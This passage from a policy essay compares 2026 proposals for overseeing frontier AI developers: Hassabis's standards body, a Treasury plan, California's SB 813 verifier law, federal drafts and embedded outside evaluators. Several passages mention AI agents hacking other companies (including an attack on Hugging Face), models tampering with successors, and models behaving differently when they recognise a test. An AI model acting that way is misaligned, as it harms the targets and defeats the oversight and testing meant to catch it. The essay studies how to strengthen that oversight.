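By late September the body has its results and needs a pass mark, but the essay doesn't set one, which is its largest gap. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix them, so a high score isn't enough to decide whether the developer should release it. The body could pass the model if its safeguards hold up, or restrict it to vetted partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Hassabis mentions neither option. He also doesn't say whether the staff or the board would decide, what majority the board would need, or whether a member from one company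 could vote on a competitor's model.

During the voluntary phase, a developer can still release a model that fails. Once a pass becomes compulsory, a developer whose model fails loses access to the US market and will want to appeal, but the plan does not name anyone to hear the appeal. If a federal agency first had to review the decision to fail the model, as the Alpine ruling suggests, it would have only a few days before the planned release.

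The developer would work with the body to fix any critical weakness found after release. This could work for a model that runs on the company's own servers. Hassabis would apply the same process to open models, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. He gives no rule for when an updated model needs a new review.

If the danger were serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. Hassabis describes this power, the body's most drastic, in half a sentence and doesn't say who would make the decision, how long the slowdown could last, or what would happen to a company that refused. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break US antitrust law, so the body would probably need the backing of Congress or a federal agency. It would also have to monitor training, which a review of finished models doesn't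 cover.

### The Treasury plan and what became of it

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would vet AI models and report to the SEC, much as FINRA does, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal (2026). Financial firms and AI companies would help set the safety standards. This would give a say to banks, which have a lot to lose from AI-assisted hacking, but not to the general public. In July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it.

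Although the SEC regulates financial markets and both OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held, Kahn points out that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Congress gave it that authority for securities, and would probably have to extend it before a body under the SEC could keep an AI model off the market.

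| | June 2026 order | Hassabis's body | Treasury plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | NSA director, after consulting other officials | Board with an independent majority, or its staff | Undisclosed |
| Who appoints them | The President | Undefined | Undisclosed |
| Who pays | The government | Mostly industry | Undecided |
| What they may inspect | Hacking skills of models that developers choose to share | Hacking, biological and other serious risks, deception | Undecided |
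| What follows a bad result | No penalty in the order | Nothing at first, later no US release | Undisclosed |

Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, quotes this post and describes the Treasury's regulator as reporting to a Treasury official. Either the plan had changed since July or one of the two accounts is wrong. On September 25 Trump said that Bessent would stay at the Treasury and not become his AI czar, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*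 (2026).

The White House then turned to a voluntary accord with six AI companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the accord as a path towards self-regulation. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. The task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). As a former chair of the SEC, Clayton has experience of supervising FINRA.

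The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). A few days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, which does not need a new regulator. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, predicted that Clayton would give the six companies implicit approval to set up a self-regulatory organisation themselves.

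In late October, outside groups were still proposing rules while the task force worked out how the government should deal with developers. One proposal would make companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Hassabis had told Axios he hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026, but in early December that looked very unlikely.

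### The case for the body

Hassabis's proposal drew support from people who rarely agree. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Senator Dave McCormick among the supporters of a FINRA for frontier AI. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred the idea to direct government regulation. Support from the companies that the body would judge is weak evidence of how strict it would be, but the body could hardly begin as a voluntary scheme without that support.

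The supporters' best argument is speed. Frontier AI develops faster than federal rulemaking, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), and a private body should find it easier to replace an outdated test than a federal agency would. That advantage depends on how closely the government supervises the body. FINRA waited eight months for the SEC to approve a change to one rule, so a body that needed approval for every new test could not update its tests each quarter. A federal agency could instead approve the method for writing tests and leave individual tests to the body.

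Industry can also pay for engineers and computing that a government office would struggle to afford. Developers would get a known procedure instead of sudden orders like the one Anthropic received. Kahn adds that because the Trump administration has rejected licensing, a voluntary scheme at arm's length from the government may be the closest thing to regulation that it will accept.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would go further and create a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block models from the day it opened. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, would give self-regulatory organisations a narrow role alongside public oversight. Other critics fear that the rules would entrench the biggest companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated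 review. Hassabis partly answers this by exempting every model below the frontier, so a start-up would not face review until it built a model that could compete with those of the leading companies.

### When a voluntary review should become mandatory

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who leads the AI safety non-profit LawZero, understands the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary scheme. But he wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis also wants outside auditors to help with assessments. He says a requirement could follow quickly once the tests have proved "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would judge that or what evidence would be enough.

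Sacks feared the opposite, that the June order's voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, even after officials had rewritten the draft to forbid compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press. A vague transition gives both men reason to worry, because companies could keep the scheme voluntary for years by arguing that the tests weren't ready, and a government alarmed by one incident could quickly make it compulsory.

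A law could require developers to submit their models for testing and let the body publish its findings from the start, then make passing compulsory for each type of risk once the tests for it met criteria set in advance. The unreliability of current tests is a reasonable argument for delaying the pass requirement, but not for delaying mandatory testing. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute did not think its own tests were reliable enough to support certification. Testers would learn more from mandatory testing than from a voluntary scheme, because the companies with the most to hide could not opt out.

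### Five design problems

Later in July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accepted in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer. Elham Tabassi is a former chief AI adviser at the US standards agency, and Kat Duffy directs AI work at the Council on Foreign Relations. All three think that choosing the institution was the easy part, and that its designers still have to solve five problems: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

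On independence, Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the sellers of the bonds they graded before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a bit harsh, because companies could not switch from a single standards body, like FINRA, to a more lenient rival. But FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, and an AI body might depend on half a dozen. During the voluntary phase, any of them could threaten to leave, which would remove a large part of the budget. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore put several years of funding and model access into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one. They would also cover models that companies use only internally, which Hassabis's review would miss.

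Political pressure is a separate threat to independence. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the President. Even a private body under the SEC could therefore have a supervisor that takes orders from the White House. Gadinis prefers the approach used for international accounting standards. A full-time board with no ties to accounting firms writes those standards, and public regulators can veto its members but nothing else. For AI, he would add auditors to check that companies follow the standards. His history of the board also shows how much a government agency can influence such a body. The accounting profession set up the original committee in 1973, and it became independent only in 2001, after the SEC had refused to recognise its rules.

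National security raises problems that FINRA has never faced. Tests of a frontier model could reveal secrets useful to a foreign military, and a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearance would pass on intelligence about threats without letting the government write the tests. Appeals would still be harder because a developer can't easily contest a failing result if the reasons are classified, which would be a worse version of Spartan Capital's problem with FINRA.

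Foreign governments may not trust an American body that American companies fund, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect some funding for assessments of people's rights. This would make the body more legitimate but slower. Hassabis's 30-day review is only realistic because it covers a short list of technical dangers, and experts could not agree in a month on a passing standard for jobs or inequality. A sensible compromise would be to assess those questions separately, without delaying the release. Foreign recognition would still leave a gap because, as Kahn notes, a country could build a dangerous model for its own military and never seek access to the US market.

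Access now depends on what each company allows, usually one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Even with guaranteed access, the body would need people who know how to test frontier models, and most of them work in the private sector. Hiring them can be awkward. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its first choice for director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor resigned after about three months. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluators don't treat the job as a stop on the way to an AI company. These measures would help in time, but a body that opened next year would have to hire people who had recently left AI companies.

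Measurement is the biggest problem for Hassabis's plan. A model that keeps changing is hard to certify, benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and test results often include no estimate of uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues would have the body certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day, and state openly that its early findings are provisional. Hassabis wants a pass for each model. Neither approach is enough alone, so a panel would do better to require both and be able to withdraw a pass.

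### Separating specification, infrastructure and evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues mainly propose splitting the work among organisations with separate funding. One would take no money from AI companies and would write the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks, so that different evaluators could compare their results. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

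This protects the standards better than reserving board seats for independent experts, because a company could not threaten the budget of the people who write them. But evaluators would need a deliberate way to pass what they learn to the people who write the standards, which is easier when one body does both jobs. Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would provide the neutral funding, or who would act as certifier and decide, based on an evaluation, whether to allow a release.

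By October, when it seemed the six companies might build the organisation themselves, Nguyen was suggesting a milder safeguard. Banks and hospitals that use AI, government laboratories and public interest groups would join as an extra class of members and advise on the standards. These members could complain publicly or go to a government overseer if the companies ignored their advice. The companies could still write the standards and pay for the organisation, which he and his co-authors had tried to prevent in July.

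## Licensed private verifiers in US state laws and federal proposals

Hassabis would give one standards body authority over every frontier developer in the US market. Under other plans, the government would license several private verifiers, which would compete for developers' business. California passed a law on these independent verification organizations (IVOs) in September 2026, Connecticut authorised a pilot, and two members of Congress drafted a federal scheme. The plans give developers different reasons to hire a verifier, from a legal requirement to the hope of impressing customers.

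### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, who studies how to design legal systems for AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described the basic mechanism in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought that governments lacked the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules, and that companies regulating themselves would not answer to the public. Under their plan, a government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice.

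With self-driving cars, for example, a government could set a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles. One private regulator might inspect the cars' software while another analysed data from the road. Whichever kept crashes below the limit at the lowest cost would attract customers, and the government could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose customers' cars crashed too often. Officials would have to count crashes but would not need to know how to inspect the software. The plan therefore depends on results that a government can measure. Unlike crashes, the disasters that worry people most about frontier AI do not happen often enough to count.

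### Ball's bargain

Dean Ball published *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. He credits Hadfield and Clark for his challenge to the assumption that only a government can regulate, but he replaces the compulsory purchase in their proposal with an incentive.

A developer can choose to be overseen by a government-authorised private body, which checks that the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In exchange, the developer is protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits seeking compensation for harm, when customers misuse its models. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to write thousands of convincing messages and steals people's savings. The victims could sue the criminal, if they could find him, but they could not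 make the developer pay for failing to prevent the fraud.

This protection does not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, though Ball would let lawmakers add a subject such as algorithmic bias to the scheme, along with a matching protection. The protection probably would not cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers without being asked, because no customer has misused it.

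A developer would lose the protection if its private body revoked its certification for no longer meeting the standard. The protection would also not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government would audit the private bodies and could take away the licence of one that ignored its clients' violations.

Ball's main objection to a single federal regulator is political. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and he expects them to lobby any central regulator to slow AI down, perhaps by requiring a licensed human to review its work. He also worries that the regulator would be underfunded. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips, still lacked money and modern computers in 2025, although both parties supported its work. Private bodies could raise money elsewhere and adopt new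 technology sooner. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who may risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly. Ball thinks the British and American AI safety institutes recruited well, so he does not claim that governments can't find good staff.

The lobbying argument is strong against a regulator with power over every use of AI, but much weaker against one that only tests for risks like biological weapons and hacking, because that regulator could not decide whether a lawyer must check a contract. The funding argument also applies to Ball's plan. A public office would still have to license the private bodies, audit them and notice when they were too lenient with a client, and Congress could underfund that office too.

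Ball would have the private bodies oversee whole companies, including the models they use only internally, because individual models change too often. Developers already update their models almost every week, and future models may keep learning after release.

### What California enacted

Fathom was the source of California's SB 813, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill for state senators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. He signed both SB 813 and a companion bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

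The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes California's Government Operations Agency responsible for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An AI auditor can be any person, partnership, university, non-profit or company that audits AI for others. To become an IVO, an auditor must show that it knows how to assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable measures of them. Its application must list the benchmarks and methods it plans to use.

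By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish the application requirements and the criteria for choosing IVOs, and develop procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The deadline applies to these rules, so the agency could designate the first IVO later. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) overstates the requirement by describing the date as a deadline for certifying verifiers.

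To limit conflicts of interest, the law lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate but bars it from accepting payment that depends on the results. The agency must also consider whether the IVO is independent of the company in its operations and management and free to reach its own conclusions. Reasons for suspension include conflicts of interest, false statements in an audit report, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses.

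These rules would stop a developer from paying a bonus for a good result, but the developer could still hire a different verifier the next year, and the prospect of being replaced could influence a verifier just as much. The text also sets no waiting period before an IVO's employees can go to work for a company they have assessed, although the agency could add one to its criteria.

Developers sometimes provide support other than fees. Stan reports that when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. METR used a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. The agency will have to decide whether help on this scale counts as operational dependence. Banning such help would make some investigations unaffordable unless somebody else paid for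 the computing.

SB 813 gives an IVO no right to inspect anything. No developer has to hire one, and a developer that does can negotiate how much the IVO sees. The law creates no certificate for a model or a company, and the agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. If someone later sues the developer, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

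Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding. The report does not have to include the IVO's findings about any AI model. The reports will help officials compare how verifiers operate, but they may not show which verifier missed a serious problem.

The law's closest equivalent to a mixed panel is the working groups that will help the agency identify standards and write its criteria. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature. But the groups only advise, and the law does not specify their size or whether industry engineers may outnumber the other members.

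### How certified developers lost their legal protection

The 2025 version of SB 813 was much closer to Ball's bargain. California's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time, and these would have certified AI models and applications. They could also have withdrawn certification from a model that no longer met their requirements. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive versions, which show lawmakers weakening the reward for certification and then removing it:

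| Version | Who would approve verifiers | What an assessment would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Give a certified developer a defence against liability |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Make the court presume reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No presumption of reasonable care |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Count as relevant evidence |

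If a faulty AI model caused a small business to lose its records, the March version would have let the developer defend itself against a property damage claim by showing that the model was certified at the time. The law firm Pillsbury called this a powerful defence. The defence went further than Ball's plan because it covered harm that a model caused, not just harm from a customer's misuse. To win under the May version, the business would have had to overcome the presumption that the developer was careful. Under the enacted law, there is no such presumption, and the developer can offer its audit as one piece of evidence among many.

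A Senate committee held the bill back in May 2025, and its author revived it in January 2026 without the presumption. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists a Senate vote of 31–7 that month. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a mid-2026 version would have had a commission write two levels of standards, the lower for systems that met the requirements of state law and the higher for systems that substantially exceeded them. Lawmakers dropped the commission and the two levels. The Assembly passed the final version 67–6 on August 30, and no senator voted against it.

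A late amendment also changed the law's definition of an audit. An earlier draft had described an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. Under the enacted definition, the auditor assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. IVOs still need expertise in the risks of the models themselves, so they could do much more than this. But a company that wants an inexpensive audit may decide a review of its procedures is enough.

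Removing the legal protection was reasonable when no verifier had a record under the scheme. With the protection in place, a mistaken certificate based on unproven tests could have left injured people without compensation. But removing it also took away developers' main reason to volunteer. A company may even fear that a critical audit would help someone suing it. Customers and insurers might still ask for verification, though the Certification Working Group found little such demand in 2024.

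AB 1405 could affect the supply of auditors more than SB 813 does. It requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this concern because it requires the agency to follow existing audit standards and accept equivalent reports where practicable.

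### California's plan for compulsory verification

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which directs the agency to finish its IVO rules by May 1, 2027, eight months before the legal deadline. The order cites recent cases, some unnoticed for months, in which AI agents defeated security controls and hacked other companies. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to keep the earlier date.

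The order also asked for advice on four possible changes to state law. Large frontier developers would have to let IVOs work on site and have an outside body verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments they already file with the state. They would also have to build a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test regularly, and report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

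The September press release also mentioned the possibility of third parties writing developers' safety plans, though the order itself asks only about verifying them. It would be a bad idea for the same organisation to write a plan and then check whether it was adequate, because it would be judging its own work.

The agency answered in November, after consulting four outside experts, including Hadfield. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement,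 in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. They would bring California much closer to Hadfield and Clark's original plan, in which companies had to buy verification and a government decided what it should achieve. They would also separate setting the standards for verification from doing the verification. The September order had raised the possibility of letting an IVO judge whether the standards for verifying a developer's documents were adequate, which would have given a verifier influence over how demanding its own work should be. In November the agency recommended that the state set the baseline.

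The shutdown power would need careful design because an IVO that knows a model well may be the first to notice an emergency, but a private company should not be able to order a competitor's product off the market on its own. Leaving the order to the state solves this problem, as long as the IVO can reach an official who understands the warning and has the authority to act on it that day.

### Other US states and Congress

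Virginia was the first US state to pass legislation on the IVO model, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Its lawmakers ordered a formal study in April 2026. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. The state will set safety outcomes, independent experts will verify whether products meet them, and participating companies can use the result to attract customers. The pilot could show whether buyers care about verification, which is only an assumption in California's law. But companies that expect to do well are the most likely to volunteer, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

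Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These developers might well hire a verifier that California has already designated, especially if the same work can satisfy both states. The Illinois requirement could therefore create some of the demand that California's law lacks.

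Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. As Fathom describes it, the draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, license IVOs to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risks. The oversight would last as long as the models were in use, unlike Hassabis's 30-day review before release.

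If an IVO finds, for example, that a model on sale can help someone attack a power grid, it notifies the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of any US states that have opted in. The IVO cannot withdraw the model itself. Depending on the violation, the attorneys general can ask a court to order the company to stop, or seek penalties. The company can then defend itself before a judge.

This gives developers more protection than a panel that could stop sales on its own. It would probably also avoid the problem FINRA had in the Alpine case, because a court would make the final decision instead of a private body. The disadvantage is that several people have to act before anything happens. An attorney general's office may have no one who can judge whether the IVO is right, and the company could continue to sell the model while lawyers prepare the case. Letting US states go to court themselves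 helps if the US Attorney General, whom the President can dismiss, does not want to act.

The draft also depends heavily on CAISI, which lost two directors within months in 2026. With so little continuity in its leadership, it would have to write safety standards, judge applications and supervise private organisations that could probably pay their engineers much more. Licensing would leave government staff fewer models to test, but supervising the verifiers takes much of the same technical knowledge.

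### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

The week after the draft appeared, Anthropic published an *Advanced AI Framework* and an essay by Amodei. OpenAI had already published a guide to third-party testing on May 29 and a plan for government oversight a few days later. Fathom compares the companies' proposals with the federal draft. As the source of SB 813, Fathom has a stake in making its model look popular, but it openly identifies where the proposals fall short of that model.

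| | California's SB 813 | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How an assessor gets the job | A developer may hire a designated IVO | CAISI licenses IVOs | Licensing, with limits on shopping for a lenient assessor | The developer hires an auditor |
| What the government sets | Criteria for verifiers | Safety outcomes, through CAISI | Safety outcomes, through CAISI | Audit methods, through CAISI |
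| Who can block a release | Nobody | A court, at an attorney general's request | The government | Nobody, as the government only advises |

Anthropic accepts that self-assessment by developers is not enough. It wants qualified independent evaluators, with standards, licences and pooled funding to build up the profession. Under its proposal, if an evaluator found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's release. A public body would then make the final decision, as the court cases on FINRA suggest it should.

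OpenAI's plan would let developers choose their own auditors, who would not need a government licence or have to meet the financial independence rules that would come with one. CAISI would decide how to conduct an audit but not how safe a model has to be. An auditor could therefore follow the approved method, find that a model can help novices make a pathogen, and have no standard by which to fail it. The plan would also give officials continuing information about powerful models that companies use internally, the security of those models and progress towards recursive self-improvement. This information is useful, but officials could do little with it because their role would be only advisory.

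By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua. That sounds stricter than its June plan, but mandatory testing does not necessarily give anyone the power to stop a release.

OpenAI's guide notes that a model's abilities depend on the "harness" around it (including its tools, its memory and how much computing an evaluator lets it use on a task). Fathom compares testing a model alone to crash-testing an engine without the car. A model that seems harmless in a ten-minute test without internet access may be dangerous when a customer gives it a week and a set of hacking tools. CDT adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings. A standard would therefore have to specify the tools and computing for each test, or two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about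 the same model.

Fathom presents Google DeepMind as moving in the same direction, mainly because DeepMind's head of frontier policy called for a "fluid, dynamic, standards-based approach" on a podcast. This is weak evidence, because almost anyone could agree with that phrase and Hassabis proposed a single standards body a month later.

### Competition among verifiers

Ball thinks competition would improve oversight, as it does other services. Nobody yet knows the best way to assess a frontier developer. If the government authorised several private bodies, one might develop better automated tests while another learned to find security problems by interviewing staff. They would also compete on cost. A single regulator that chose a poor method could impose it on the whole industry for years, and a developer that found it useless could not switch to another assessor.

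However, the developer is the verifier's customer and may simply want to pass. Under Ball's plan, a certificate from a lenient verifier would bring the same legal protection as one from a strict verifier, so a developer would have little reason to pay for the harder test. There are so few frontier developers that a verifier could lose a fifth of its income if one client left. Other industries have had serious trouble with inspectors who depend on the companies they inspect.

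Competition could reward strictness if a certificate's value depended on who issued it. A bank buying an AI system might insist on a verifier known for finding problems, and an insurer might charge less to cover a model that passed a difficult test. Buyers would need a way to compare verifiers, as companies can compare auditors using PCAOB inspection results, but SB 813 requires no comparable figures.

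Hadfield and Clark propose that the government judge private regulators by their results, but this doesn't work well for rare disasters. Suppose a strict verifier's clients together have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax verifier's clients have a 1% chance. After five years, the lax verifier would still have about a 95% chance of a clean record (0.99⁵), compared with 99.5% for the strict one. The chance of a catastrophe among the lax verifier's clients would reach 50% only after about 69 years, and the government would learn of the problem from the catastrophe itself.

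Competition among verifiers is much easier to defend for common harms such as fraud, damaged files or bad financial advice, because a government could compare complaints and losses after a year or two. Fathom similarly wants a voluntary system for harm to people and property, with market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance as incentives. It thinks verification should be compulsory for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, and accepts that a competitive market fits less naturally there. This concession carries some weight because Fathom has spent two years developing the market model.

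Even where several verifiers are licensed, a developer that hires only one gets one set of tests for its model, and those tests may miss a danger that another verifier would have found. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that a company bring in several organisations would help more than competition alone. Verifiers could also learn from one another if they published their methods, but SB 813 lets them remove trade secrets from their annual reports, and a verifier with a better test might want to keep it from competitors.

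The proposed safeguards differ in how much they change a verifier's incentives. California's ban on payments that depend on results is easy to enforce but leaves the developer free to switch verifiers. The threat of losing a licence is stronger, provided that the licensing office can recognise bad work. Lawmakers could strengthen it further by ending a developer's legal protection when its verifier loses its licence, which would make it risky to choose a lax verifier. But officials might then hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so would harm the verifier's other clients.

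Pooled funding, which Anthropic supports, goes further than this by having developers pay into a common fund and a public office assign the verifiers. No company could then punish a critical verifier by withholding fees or switching to another. Verifiers could still compete by showing the office that their methods worked. The office could plant flaws in a model, give it to several verifiers, and compare what they found. This would measure their skill without waiting for a disaster, though verifiers might do well on planted flaws and still miss kinds of danger that nobody had thought to plant.

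## Outside auditors inside AI companies today

California has not yet designated an IVO, and Congress has only a draft of the federal licensing scheme. But AI companies have already invited outsiders to assess safety from the inside. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. These assessors can see far more than earlier outside testers could, but they cannot certify anything, and each company keeps some control over what they publish.

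### Why assessors want to be inside

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its public release. Hassabis's 30-day review would work similarly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a model with unintended aims could do serious damage in that time, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

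Apollo's main example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which happened so early in development that testing the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo hopes to do more of this work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about internal use is hard to dispute.

### What a full audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such work. Its 48 authors include Dean Ball, Yoshua Bengio and staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so some of them hoped to do the auditing they proposed.

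Under their plan, an auditor would check whether a developer's safety claims are true and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If a company says it monitors every AI agent its staff use, the auditor would check whether it does and how well the monitoring works. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would also cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if it never goes on sale.

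Audits differ in how far the auditor has to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company supplies about a particular system | The best existing practice, and a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, with a wider view of the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
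| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company is careless. A certifying panel would therefore need one rule for how safe a developer has to be and another for how strong the evidence has to be.

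Auditors need more access at higher levels. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and how a company divides its computing among projects. Computing records could be especially useful above AAL-2, because a large unexplained use might reveal a model the company had not disclosed to the auditor. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI model could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but the auditor would have to trust the summary.

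Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with automatic monitoring of things that change every week. This deals with outdated certificates better than a fixed expiry date, since a company might retrain a model the day after an audit or leave it unchanged for a year.

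The plan would also require waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and audit firms, and standard contracts so that developers cannot shop for lenient terms. A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues proposed less about who should pay for audits, and called for urgent work on alternatives to fees from the audited company.

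### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

The six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of what it knows could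 help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to read the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

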